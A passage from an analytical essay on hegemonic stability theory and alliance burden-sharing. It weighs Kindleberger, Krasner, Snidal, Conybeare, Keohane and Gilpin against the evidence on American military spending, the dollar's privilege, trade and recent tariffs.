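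These conversions apply coefficients from the cold war and the decades after it to today's budgets, so little beyond their order of magnitude can be trusted. The best estimates suggest that allies cut their own spending by between almost nothing and about ten cents for each extra dollar the United States spends, most likely by a few cents. If that is right, American cuts alone would not lead allies to replace much of the lost spending, at least if the American promise to defend them remained as believable as before.

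The alliance could still have a large overall effect on spending even if allies react little to changes in each other's spending. Suppose Belgium has spent half as much as it would have spent alone in every year since 1949. In a regression with a constant for each country, Belgium's constant would absorb this gap, and ρ would measure only Belgium's reactions to later changes. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their test, which uses growth rates, has the same limitation. It would not detect free-riding by an ally that started out exploiting the largest member and then matched its growth in spending.

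Measuring the permanent effect would require knowing what Belgium would spend outside NATO, and research on alliances in general hasn't settled even whether they raise or lower military spending. According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, there is little consensus on whether alliances change members' spending overall, partly because threatened states tend to seek allies and arm themselves at the same time. Alliances may even raise U.S. military spending.

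## Does an open world economy need one leader to pay for it?

A hegemon may also do economic work outside its defence budget, such as keeping its market open in a slump or lending to foreign banks in a panic. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country did this work after 1929. Kindleberger had helped design the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a history of the debate that followed, suggests that this experience taught him how much a dominant state can do when it tries.

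### The work of a stabiliser

Kindleberger named three tasks in 1973 and later added two more. The table compares them with what happened around 1930. The lending figures come from *The Impact of the Depression*, and most of the other events come from Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976).

| Task | Why it helps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a market open for distress goods, which producers cannot sell elsewhere | Exporters can still earn the money to pay their debts | The United States raised its tariffs in 1930 and Britain in 1931 |
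| Lend abroad steadily, or lend more in bad times | Debtor countries don't have to cut their imports suddenly | New foreign issues in the United States fell from $842 million in the first half of 1928 to $409 million in the second |
| Provide emergency credit | Banks and governments that are basically sound survive a panic | Britain was too weak to act as lender of last resort and left the gold standard in September 1931 |
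| Keep exchange rates fairly stable (added later) | Countries have less reason to devalue or raise tariffs against each other | Britain, the United States and France left gold in different years between 1931 and 1936 |
| Coordinate economic policies (added later) | Countries don't all cut back at once | President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold before the London conference of 1933, which undermined it |

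In the 1920s, American investors lent to Germany, Germany paid war reparations to France and Britain, and France and Britain repaid their war debts to the United States. When Americans stopped lending, reparations and war debts became much harder to pay.

Britain did much of the work of stabilising the world economy before 1914, when foreign banks kept their reserves in London and the Bank of England could lend in an emergency. By 1929 its economy was only a quarter the size of America's, and it had fixed the pound at too high a value. The United States had the means to take over but was mostly concerned with its own economy. It refused to treat war debts and reparations as one problem, and it stayed away from the 1932 conference that in effect ended reparations. But the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tried to keep its interest rates below London's in the late 1920s to protect the pound,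 and in 1931 President Hoover proposed suspending payments on both war debts and reparations.

Kindleberger called the underlying problem "considerable latent instability in the system and the absence of a stabilizer", in a passage quoted in *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015). He treated stability as a public good, so he expected small countries to free ride and the leader to "take on an undue share of the burdens of the system". Olson described the same pattern as the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but Kindleberger regarded it as something a leader had to accept. He returned to the theme in *Dominance and leadership in the international economy* (Kindleberger, 1978), and used the same title for an article in 1981. There he worried less about an overbearing leader than about a world full of free riders waiting for another country to take charge.

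He also insisted on a single stabiliser, which doesn't follow from the public-good argument alone. The best reason for having one is emergency credit. If depositors are trying to withdraw $100 million from a bank, a loan of $60 million may pay off only those at the front of the queue. Either one lender can cover the whole sum, or several have to agree within days on how much each will lend.

The Depression is only one case, and it has a rival explanation. Many economic historians now put most of the blame on the gold standard. In the late 1920s the United States and France drew in large amounts of gold, which left other central banks short of reserves and under pressure to tighten credit. A generous leader could have relieved that pressure, but countries could also have relieved it by abandoning gold sooner. On this account, the world needed better rules at least as much as a leader. Kindleberger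 (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, himself allowed that the years after 1945 might have gone better both because economists had learned something and because the United States was leading.

### Does the leader pay or get paid?

The political scientist Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in 1980, although he didn't agree with it. He was describing the work of Kindleberger and of the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. The three disagreed about why a dominant state would keep the world economy open.

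*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. In Kindleberger's benevolent version, the leader pays for order because its own gain exceeds the whole cost, and everyone else free-rides. In the coercive version, the leader sets rules that suit it and makes others contribute. Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the most powerful members of any social order, including the order among states, shape it to serve their own interests.

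Krasner explained why a hegemon would want open trade even if it cared only about itself. Open trade raises its income and, while it keeps its technological lead, its growth. It also lets the hegemon threaten to cut off trade. In 1960 exports and imports together came to 9.5% of national output in the United States and 36.2% in Canada (Webb and Krasner 1989, *Hegemonic stability theory*). If trade between them had stopped, Canada would have had to reorganise far more of its economy than the United States. A large state can use that difference to get concessions unrelated to trade.

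The two versions differ on who bears the cost. A benevolent hegemon pays more than its share because it has no good way to make others pay, while a coercive one can make them pay and may gain more than it spends. An open American market is therefore weak evidence about whether Americans are subsidising the world.

Leading powers have both forced other countries to open their economies and tolerated their trade barriers. Britain forced India into the world economy and often intervened in Latin America. After 1945 the United States used its economic leverage over Britain to end the preferences that Britain gave its empire. But it also accepted Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market, which discriminated against American goods. Krasner argues that Washington did so to keep Japan and Western Europe on its side against the Soviet Union. If so, the United States was trading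 access to its market for allies, and part of the cost should be attributed to its security policy.

### Krasner's six periods

Krasner tested whether trade opens when a hegemon rises and closes when it declines. He measured openness by tariffs, by trade as a share of national income, and by how much rich countries traded within their own blocs, for instance with their colonies. He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment.

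| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–79 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–13 | Britain, declining further | Opened | No |
| 1919–39 | United States, now the strongest economy | Closed | No |
| 1945–60 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the early 1970s | United States, declining | Opened further | No |

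Three successes out of six is what one would expect from tossing a coin. Keohane made the same count in *Problematic Lucidity* (1997), though he credited the article with setting the agenda for years of research. Even the first success was only partial, because the United States kept its tariffs high throughout the nineteenth century and Britain could not stop it.

The result for 1919–39 also depends on how a hegemon is defined. In the late 1920s the American economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, but America's share of world trade was only 26% larger than Britain's. In 1880 Britain's share had been more than twice France's. If trade is the test, one could say that there was no hegemon between the wars, which would fit the closure of the world economy in those years. But in 1950 the American share was still only 44% larger than Britain's, and Krasner counts the United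 States as a hegemon by then. Its foreign investment had grown much more relative to Britain's, from 1.5 times as large to more than seven times.

Britain is an awkward case too. Its economy was already smaller than America's in 1860. Keohane (1982) noted in *The demand for international regimes* that researchers were starting to doubt whether Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense.

Krasner responded by adding delays to the theory. He argued that states change course only after a catastrophe, and that each policy strengthens the groups that profit from it. Free trade enriched London's bankers, who then defended it long after Britain had begun to decline. A century of American tariffs had built up industries that competed with imports, and in the 1920s Congress gave almost any of them the protection it asked for. Both stories are plausible, but Webb and Krasner admitted in 1989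 that nobody had yet analysed the delays systematically, and a theory that allows delays of any length can fit almost any sequence of events.

The evidence on international monetary systems is similar. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* examined the classical gold standard, the interwar years and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which lasted until 1971. He considered separately how each system began, worked and broke down. In Cohen's summary, some of the evidence supported the theory and some contradicted it, and a hegemon seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for monetary stability.

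### Could a few middling states do the job?

Snidal mainly objects that the theory assumes states cannot act together. A small group of states can supply the good without a hegemon if each gains enough from it, and a leader's decline may even lead to more cooperation.

An invented example with five states shows how. As with Big and Little Atlantis, each unit of the good costs 1, and each state values G units at its weight times ln G. The weights add up to 100, so the five together do best with 100 units.

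At first one leader has a weight of 60 and four other states have 10 each. The leader buys 60 units, the same amount it would buy if it were alone, and pays for all of them but gets 60% of the benefit. The other four won't join a deal in which all five states pay in proportion to their weights. The deal would raise the total from 60 units to 100, but each small state would pay 10 for an improvement worth about 5 to it.

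Now suppose the leader declines and others catch up, so that four states have weights of 24 and the fifth has 4.

| What the four middling states do | Total supplied | What each contributor pays | Net gain of each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 24 | 6 | 70.3 |
| Two cooperate | 48 | 24 | 68.9 |
| Three cooperate | 72 | 24 | 78.6 |
| All four cooperate | 96 | 24 | 85.5 |

The first row assumes that the four split the cost evenly. Cooperation isn't worthwhile for two states, but it is for three, even though the fourth middling state and the small one pay nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling called the smallest group that gains this way a k-group. The three states supply 72 units, more than the old leader did. None of them has a reason to drop out, because the other two would then stop cooperating too and everyone would return to the first row. If the former leader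 is one of the three, it pays a third of the cost instead of all of it.

The group will probably not grow to four, because a fourth member would do better by leaving. The other three would still provide 72 units, which it could use for free. That would be worth 102.6 to it, compared with 85.5 if it stayed. Free riding therefore continues even after the leader declines.

The first row shows the outcome Kindleberger feared, in which the middling states fail to agree and the total falls from 60 to 24. He and Snidal therefore disagree mostly about how easily a few states can reach and keep an agreement. Trade negotiators can take years to agree, but lenders in a banking panic can't, so Snidal's argument is more convincing for tariffs than for emergency credit.

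Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish with the hegemon, but they thought he had defended the point badly and offered their own model. Keohane, who named the theory, also argued that nothing in Olson's logic limits leadership to one state.

### Is open trade a public good at all?

The benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory assumes that open trade is non-rival and non-excludable. Morrison spells out this premise in *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933*, and John Conybeare attacked it in *Public Goods, Prisoners' Dilemmas and the International Political Economy* (1984). A country can easily admit one neighbour's goods and tax another's, so access to its market is excludable and it can charge for that access.

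Conybeare's second point was that a large state may do better with a tariff than without one. Suppose Large buys 45 million tonnes of steel a year from abroad at $65 a tonne, and then imposes a tariff of $30 a tonne. Its buyers cut back to 30 million tonnes. The exporters can't easily sell the rest elsewhere, so they lower their price to $50, and Large's buyers pay $80. If supply and demand follow straight lines, the sums work out like this:

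| | Gain or loss, $ million |
|---|---|
| Large's government (tariff revenue) | +900 |
| Large's steel buyers | −562.5 |
| Large as a whole | +337.5 |
| Foreign exporters | −562.5 |
| Everyone together | −225 |

A small country buys too little to lower the world price by imposing a tariff, so its own buyers would pay the whole tariff. The state with the most to gain from closing its market may therefore be the leader that is supposed to keep it open.

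The gain disappears if the exporters' governments retaliate with their own tariffs. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, defended the theory against Conybeare and Snidal, who she thought had overstated their case. She argued in part that a hegemon that cares about its long-run reputation may pass up the immediate gain from a tariff. That gives a patient hegemon a good reason to keep its market open, but open trade is then a bargain it keeps for its own benefit rather than a gift.

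Conybeare's objection is much weaker against the other half of Kindleberger's theory, because financial stability is much closer to a public good than market access is. A lender can refuse credit to a particular bank or country, but if its lending stops a panic, banks elsewhere are safer whether or not they contributed.

### Rules that outlast their maker

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane asked what happens to an open economy once its leader has declined. He accepted that American power had helped to create the postwar institutions, but thought they were easier to maintain than to create. States that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises, and institutions make it easier to strike bargains and to see who is cheating. Members may therefore maintain the rules out of self-interest, even if none of them would have taken on the burden of setting them up.

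Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned in the 1970s that American decline would make the world economy less stable and less open, but the following years seemed to contradict them. According to Webb and Krasner, the American share of the rich countries' combined output fell from about 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970. Yet from 1980 to 1987 the volume of world trade grew by 2.9% a year, against 2.1% for output, and governments had made it much easier to move capital across borders.

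Webb and Krasner listed several ways to defend the theory. One was to argue that the United States was still a hegemon, since its share of output stayed at about 40% from 1970 to 1986. Keohane later conceded that he had declared American hegemony over too early. This argument preserves the theory, but it also means that the 1980s did not test Keohane's claim about what happens after hegemony ends.

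Another argument was that only a crisis tests a stabiliser. When several developing countries could not pay their debts in the early 1980s, the United States provided emergency finance and kept its market open to their goods. Kindleberger would have wanted this, but it doesn't show that a group of lenders would have failed. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a group of great powers had taken over as stabiliser in the mid-1970s, and that such a group needs an institution to hold its members to their agreements.

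Webb and Krasner preferred an explanation based on security. Governments care whether a rival gains more from trade than they do, and during the cold war the countries that opened their economies to each other were nearly all on the American side. A common enemy may have kept trade open when American economic power no longer could. That suggests trade should have become less open after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Instead, governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, though by then the United States was again far ahead of every other country.

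*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) presents a model in which Kindleberger and Keohane are each partly right. In every period, the largest economy chooses between trade under rules and trade under power, where it uses its size to get better terms. Rules are costly to set up but easy to abandon. A true hegemon prefers rules because, without them, smaller countries would expect it to exploit them so badly that they would refuse to trade on its terms. A country that is merely dominant prefers power, at least in the short run.

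Only a hegemon will create rules. But a dominant country that inherits them may keep them if it expects to lose its lead, to stop the next leader from exploiting it. This requires governments to be patient and leadership to change hands often enough. The cost of setting up rules also has to be moderate. If it is too high, no country creates them, and if it is too low, leaders drop them whenever it suits them because they can easily restore them. Rules are harder to maintain with two rival leaders, because each is tempted to exploit its market power or leave the upkeep to the other.

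The model assumes that a hegemon prefers rules, so it isn't independent evidence for Kindleberger's view. But it does give a reason why a leader in relative decline might turn against an order it built, which is hard to explain with Keohane's argument.

### Charging for access

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every country, then negotiated lower rates with partners that offered something in return. Japan, for example, accepted a 15% tariff on most of its goods and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. After the Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs in February 2026, the administration imposed a temporary global tariff under a different law.

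This is very hard to reconcile with the benevolent version, in which the leader keeps its market open at its own expense. It fits Conybeare's point that a large state can charge for access. It also fits Carvalho and colleagues' model of a dominant country switching from rules to power, which they wrote with recent American policy in mind. They note that the United States no longer seems willing to underwrite a rules-based trading system, and that China has shown no desire to take over that role. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) was more hopeful about China, describing it as a major supporter of the existing economic order, and said that Europe and others were also doing part of the hegemon's work.

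Carvalho and colleagues date the first alarming signs of trouble with the WTO's rules to the 10 to 15 years before 2025, when members increasingly broke the rules and left disputes unresolved. Still, the WTO has 166 members that account for about 98% of world trade, and most of them did not answer the American tariffs by raising their own against everyone, as many countries had after 1930. Keohane's followers can credit the institutions for this. But governments that feared still higher American tariffs would have held back too, so their restraint doesn't show whether the rules can survive without American support.

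Emergency lending has become more selective. In the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve supplied dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, though it chose which ones. In October 2025, the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina, whose president was a political ally of Donald Trump. A loan to one friendly government is closer to a club good than to the general backstop Kindleberger had in mind. But it doesn't prove that the United States would refuse to lend widely in a worldwide panic that also endangered its own banks. A few years of trade without a willing stabiliser would not show that Kindleberger was wrong, because world trade also grew in the late 1920s, before the panic.

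## Do a hegemon's costs outgrow what it gains?

A hegemon may stop upholding an international order because it no longer wants to or because it can no longer afford to. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) argued that dominant states tend to become unable to afford it, because once they stop expanding, the cost of keeping their position tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it.

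### How Gilpin's mechanism works

A rising state expands as long as another province, colony or market brings in more than it costs. It takes the easiest gains first, so each further step brings in less, and it stops when the next one would only break even. At that point it still has a large surplus from its earlier gains. Gilpin's theory explains how that surplus disappears.

Costs rise mainly because rivals catch up. A dominant state owes its lead to some advantage in weapons, organisation or industry, and other states can copy it more cheaply than they could have invented it. German tribes learned Roman military methods, for example, and the Mongols learned Chinese metallurgy. Gilpin thought a state could slow this spread of technology but not stop it. As its rivals grow stronger, the dominant state needs more forces to stay ahead. It also pays more for them, because the best weapons keep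 getting more expensive and young people in a rich society want higher pay to become soldiers.

Meanwhile, the dominant state's economy slows. Every wave of inventions eventually runs out, and the next may begin elsewhere, as when steel, chemicals and electrical goods helped Germany rise. Workers also move from manufacturing into services, where productivity usually grows more slowly.

National income has to cover protection, consumption and investment. People in an affluent society expect more private goods and more public welfare, and governments find it very hard to cut either. If protection also costs more, less is left to invest, and growth slows further. Gilpin's clearest example is the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, which raised land taxes to pay for its fleets and armies. The taxes raised food prices, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive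 abroad. The Dutch lost their surplus, though they did not become poor, and Britain overtook them.

Free-riding allies explain only a small part of why a hegemon's costs might outgrow its gains. Gilpin took from Olson and Zeckhauser the idea that the supplier of a public good tends to overpay, and he noted that Athens, the British crown and both cold war superpowers complained about ungrateful dependants. But overpaying explains why a hegemon's costs are high, not why they would grow over time.

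Suppose a hegemon has an income of 100 that grows by 2% a year, and spends 5 on protection, a cost that grows by 4% a year. Protection takes 10% of its income after about 36 years. If its allies pay a fifth of the cost from the beginning, the hegemon's share reaches 10% of its income after about 47 years. The allies' money delays the strain by just over a decade, but the strain comes from costs growing faster than income, and the difference between those growth rates depends on rivals and productivity.

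Gilpin presented all this as generalisations from history, not as tested hypotheses, and he allowed that a society can renew itself, as Britain did several times. His expectations for the 1980s show how hard the mechanism is to apply. He thought American dominance was already under severe strain and that the future balance of power would depend largely on whether the Soviet Union could exploit Siberia's riches, but ten years later the Soviet Union had collapsed.

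### Three measures of a rising cost

"Rising cost" can mean that a hegemon spends more money, a larger share of its income, or a larger share of the whole group's spending. For the United States, these three measures have moved in different directions.

| Measure of American military spending | 1960s | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, in 2025 prices | about $530 billion (1964) | about $980 billion |
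| Share of American income | 9.0% (1964) | 3.2% |
| Share of NATO members' total | 74% (1960) | about 60% |

The first row adjusts for consumer prices, which rose a little more than tenfold. Real spending nearly doubled, but the American economy grew more than fivefold.

The second row is the relevant test of Gilpin's theory, which compares a hegemon's costs with its means to pay them. The fall from 9.0% to 3.2% shows that the military cost of American primacy has not outgrown American income since 1964. This fits Gilpin's concession that war no longer seemed to be getting more expensive faster than countries were getting richer. He also conceded that Britain and the United States had paid less for their dominance, relative to income, than earlier great powers. In the modern world, his mechanism therefore depends more on slowing growth and rising consumption than on military spending.

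The decline in the burden is much smaller if it is measured from 1950, before the United States rearmed for the Korean War. Defence spending that year was about 5% of GDP in American budget records, which define defence slightly differently from NATO.

The defence burden also measures what the United States spends, which may not be what it would cost to keep its old lead. If China doubles its navy and the United States does not respond, the American burden stays the same while its position weakens. The burden can therefore fall even as primacy becomes more expensive, if the hegemon has chosen to accept a smaller lead. This defence of Gilpin is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, because testing it requires an estimate of what the same lead would cost today.

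A small burden can also be hard to fund if other spending has already taken the money. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US government spent more on net interest than on defence. This resembles the squeeze Gilpin described, although allies' low military budgets did little to cause it.

### Territory and rivals

Extra territory, stronger rivals and reckless allies can all push a hegemon's spending above its stand-alone level, which free riding alone cannot do.

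Brands and Feaver (2019) list the usual charges against American alliances, including that they make the United States defend countries that are not vital to it and keep far larger forces than its own defence requires. The political scientist Barry Posen, who makes this case, has proposed cutting American commitments and forces abroad by 80%. He estimates that the defence budget could then fall from 3.2% to 2.5% of GDP, according to *Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Egel, Grissom and colleagues, 2016). Most of the American commitments would therefore cost about 0.7% of GDP, or roughly a fifth of the budget. Posen has no obvious reason to understate the saving, and other supporters of retrenchment expect a smaller one.

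New territory is also much cheaper to protect if its people can defend it. Finland had a capable army and a large trained reserve when it joined NATO in 2023. Its entry more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, but the American defence burden was lower in 2025 than in 2021.

Rivals have had a much larger effect. The American burden rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to about 14% in 1953, when the United States was fighting in Korea and rearming against the Soviet Union. It fell from about 6% in the mid-1980s to about 3% by 1999. During that fall, the United States kept all its NATO allies and gained three new ones, while the existing allies cut their own budgets. If free riding were the main reason for high American spending, the burden should not have halved, whereas the disappearance of the Soviet Union easily explains the drop.

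### Allies who take risks

A protected ally may pick quarrels it would otherwise avoid. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, compares such allies to "reckless drivers". The hegemon may then have to fight in a war it didn't want, which political scientists call entrapment or, more broadly, entanglement.

Suppose Little wants a disputed island worth 10 to it. Seizing it carries a 10% chance of war, and if there is no war, Little keeps the island. A war would cost Little 150 if it fought alone but only 50 if Big helped. Alone, Little expects to gain 9 and lose 15, so it doesn't seize the island. With Big's protection, it expects to gain 9 and lose 5, so it does. If the war would cost Big 100, Little's decision costs Big 10 on average, over an island Big does not care about. Big would not bear this cost without the alliance, so the ceiling on the cost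 of free riding doesn't apply.

The evidence suggests that alliances draw the United States into costly conflicts less often than their critics believe. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, found only five conflicts since 1945 in which an alliance may have done so: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those cases, he thought the allies' influence was debatable. A superpower with many allies can use loopholes in its treaties, set one ally's demands against another's, and restrain allies as well as protect them. Beckley blames America's military misadventures mainly on decisions at home.

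RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* gives a different list: the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and two conflicts short of war in the Taiwan Strait. In each case entanglement contributed but was not the only cause. The disagreement over Korea, Libya and the Balkans shows how much such lists depend on judgments about what American leaders would have done without allies to consider.

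Counting cases also gives a naval standoff the same weight as a war. Stephen Daggett (2010), in *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, a report for the US Congress, put the military cost of Vietnam at $738 billion in 2011 prices and its peak at 2.3% of GDP. About 58,000 Americans died. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who remarked that a finding that holds "except for Vietnam" has a pretty big exception. But he also took Beckley's results to mean that alliances are not the reason for any American overcommitment. Both points seem right. Entanglement is rare, so it can't explain a steady rise in a hegemon's costs, but a single case can cost more than decades of free riding by small allies.

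### The currency: a privilege and a duty

The United States also has several gains to set against these costs, and the best measured comes from the dollar's international role. In 1965 Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then the French finance minister, complained of America's "exorbitant privilege". The economist Jacques Rueff compared the system to a game of marbles in which the winners return their marbles after every round, because countries that earned dollars from the United States lent them back to it.

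Gourinchas and Rey (2022), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, define the privilege more narrowly, as the return the United States earns on its foreign assets minus the return foreigners earn on their American assets. They estimate this difference at about 2.5 percentage points a year from 1952 to 2015, or about 1 point under assumptions chosen to give a lower bound. If a country's foreign assets and foreign liabilities each equal a year's GDP, an extra 2.5 points is worth 2.5% of GDP a year. For the United States, that would pay for more than three-quarters of the 2025 defence budget.

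In a global crisis, wealth moves from the United States to the rest of the world. The United States owns many foreign shares and companies, whose prices collapse, while much of its debt is in Treasury bonds, which hold their value or rise. Between the end of 2007 and early 2009, America's net foreign assets fell by about 20% of GDP, and price changes accounted for 14 percentage points of that. They fell by another 18% of GDP during the euro crisis. Gourinchas and Rey call this transfer the "exorbitant duty". They compare the arrangement to insurance, in which the rest of the world pays a premium in normal years and the United States pays out in crises.

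The 2.5-point average already includes the losses from both crises, so subtracting them would count them twice. A better objection is that part of the extra return is a reward for risk, which any investor can earn by borrowing safely and buying shares. But Gourinchas and Rey (2007), in *From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist*, found that most of the United States' gain came from earning more than it paid within each class of assets. For example, it earned more on foreign shares than foreigners earned on American ones.

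The privilege may also have shrunk. Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri argued in *The End of Privilege* (2022) that sharply rising American share prices have given foreign owners of American companies very large gains since 2007. Estimates that start in 1952 probably capture too little of this recent change.

### Does military strength make borrowing cheaper?

The dollar's privilege counts as a gain from hegemony only if it depends on hegemony. In *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege*, Pflueger and Yared (2025) argue that it does, because investors want to lend to whichever country would win a war. In the ten years after the Second World War, inflation averaged 33% a year in the defeated countries they examine and 4% in the United States, so people who had lent to the losers lost most of their money.

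In their model, two countries sell bonds and spend the proceeds on their armed forces. Lenders pay more for the bonds of the likelier winner, which can then buy more arms, which makes it still likelier to win. If the countries are otherwise identical, the simplest version comes down to two equations:

gap = k × (2p − 1)

p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap))

Here "gap" is the stronger country's lead in military spending and p is its chance of winning a war. The number k combines how much each country can borrow, how likely war is, and how highly investors value being paid in wartime.

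If k is 1, the only solution is a gap of zero, and neither country dominates. Equality becomes unstable when k rises above 2. If k is 3, there is a stable solution with a gap of about 2.6, in which the stronger country has a 93% chance of winning. Either country could be the stronger one, depending on lenders' expectations, which then come true.

This gives military spending a return that Gilpin left out when he described protection as a drain on the economy. But it also makes hegemony more fragile. In the full model, which follows the two countries over time, a loss of confidence among lenders can make the rival dominant without a war if both countries can borrow enough. The money could therefore run short suddenly, not gradually as Gilpin expected.

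Historical evidence suggests that being a hegemon may lower a country's borrowing costs. Britain began to borrow more cheaply than the Netherlands around the time of the French invasion of 1795, and the United States began to borrow more cheaply than Britain around the First World War. Since 1980, America's borrowing advantage over five other rich countries has tended to widen when newspapers report more geopolitical tension, with a correlation of 0.45. But a country with a strong economy and sound public finances is likely to win wars and to borrow cheaply even if neither causes the other. Switzerland has paid some of the lowest interest rates in the world without being a hegemon, although rates in different currencies are not strictly comparable.

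Drezner's *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013) found little evidence that military primacy attracts private capital. Recent events also suggest that military strength isn't enough to keep lenders confident. After the United States announced its tariffs in April 2025, the dollar fell and American interest rates rose, even though America's armed forces were no weaker. Brookings' *Is the United States' exorbitant privilege in trouble?* found that Treasury yields then stayed high even as American economic data got worse, which is consistent with investors demanding a higher return for risk.

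### What do commitments do for trade?

Egel and colleagues estimated how much trade the United States would lose if it halved its security commitments. They compared fifty years of American trade with 177 countries to the number of American troops and security treaties in each country and its region five years earlier. They then converted the lost trade into lost GDP.

| Step | Annual amount, 2015 prices |
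|---|---|
| Lost trade in goods (18% of trade outside North America) | $450 billion |
| Lost trade including services | $577 billion |
| Lost American GDP | $490 billion |
| GDP gained from the budget savings of Posen's 80% cut | at most $139 billion |

By this estimate, halving the commitments would cost more than three times as much as an even deeper cut would save. A more cautious calculation, which considers only changes in the size of existing commitments, gives a loss of about $250 billion in goods trade. Under the same conversions, that is a GDP loss of roughly $270 billion, still about twice the gain.

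The result depends heavily on whether troops and treaties cause trade. The United States tends to sign treaties with countries it expects to matter, and using commitments from five years earlier doesn't solve this problem, because both sides may have expected the growth. When the model includes troops and treaties together, none of the four separate effects is statistically significant, although the combined loss is. Treaties that give American forces access to a country appear to reduce trade, though not significantly. Egel and colleagues rightly call the figures illustrative. The study is decent evidence that trade and security commitments go together, but weak evidence for a loss of $490 billion.

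### Influence over allies

In *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* (1985), Bruce Russett argued that much of what the United States gained from the postwar order was a private benefit rather than a public good that everyone shared. He also thought writers on American decline had confused a smaller share of the world's resources with less control over what happened. Susan Strange made a related argument in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987). She thought American power lay in the ability to set the structures of security, production, credit and knowledge within which other countries had to make their choices, so the United States rarely had to give orders.

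In the 1960s, according to Gilpin, the United States paid for its troops abroad and the Vietnam War partly by printing dollars, which its allies agreed to hold, in effect lending it the money. In 1967, while the United States was considering withdrawing troops from West Germany, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold. This contribution does not appear in the allies' defence budgets.

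Carla Norrlöf's *America's Global Advantage* (2010) argues that America's large market, its currency and its military power reinforce one another, so that it gets more out of the international order than it puts in. Because foreigners want dollars, for instance, Americans can import more than they export for decades.

Defense Priorities' *Phantom Empire* disputes the common belief in Washington that military commitments translate easily into power over other countries' policies. Turkey, a NATO member that hosts American forces, refused in 2003 to let the United States invade Iraq from its territory. Drezner found better evidence that allies made economic concessions to their protector during the cold war than after it, as one would expect, since an ally that feels less threatened has less reason to make them. He thought the evidence was strongest for the economic benefits of a stable order,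 but that military dominance plays only a supporting role in producing them.

### Is the hegemon a net loser?

The economist Stephen Miran argued the opposite of Norrlöf's case in *A User's Guide to Restructuring the Global Trading System* (2024), written for the investment firm Hudson Bay Capital. Foreign governments and investors buy dollars as a store of value, whatever the state of American trade. This makes the dollar too expensive, so American exports cost more, imports cost less and factories close. Miran thinks the gain from cheaper borrowing is too small to make up for this, though he counts the power to impose financial sanctions as a real benefit.

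He also thinks the cost rises as the rest of the world grows. Suppose other countries add dollar assets worth 1% of their income each year. If the United States has half of the world's income, it has to absorb an inflow worth 1% of its own. If it has a quarter, the inflow is 3%. Gourinchas and Rey's model partly supports this, since a hegemon that shrinks relative to the world suffers larger losses in crises. But the interest rate on safe debt also falls in their model, so the premium rises along with the risk.

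In April 2025, Miran, then chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States supplied two costly global public goods: its security umbrella, and the dollar and Treasury bonds. He suggested that other countries could help pay by accepting American tariffs without retaliating, buying more American goods and weapons, building factories in the United States, or writing cheques to the Treasury.

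Treasury bonds are not a public good, because if Japan owns a particular bond, nobody else can own it, and Japan had to pay for it. Miran's claim is more convincing for the financial stability that depends on those bonds.

Economists have also questioned the link between the dollar's role and the trade deficit. A country can supply the world with its currency by investing abroad, without importing more than it exports. Michael Bordo and Robert McCauley made this point in *Triffin: Dilemma or Myth?* (2017), several years before Miran's paper. The United States exported more than it imported for most of the 1950s and 1960s, when the dollar was at least as dominant as it is now. The euro area issues the second most important reserve currency and usually runs a trade surplus.

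The timing doesn't fit well either. Central banks held about $6.6 trillion in dollar reserves at the end of both 2018 and 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund, while the United States ran current account deficits totaling well over $4 trillion in between. Maurice Obstfeld, in *The U.S. Trade Deficit: Myths and Realities* (2025), puts more weight on low saving by Americans and their government. Manufacturing has lost a large share of jobs even in Germany and Japan, which have mostly run surpluses.

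These replies are strongest against the claim that central banks' reserves force the United States into deficit. They are weaker against the broader claim, which most economists would accept, that foreign demand for American assets of all kinds raises the dollar's value. But a strong dollar also makes imports cheaper for American households, so harm to exporters doesn't by itself mean the country loses.

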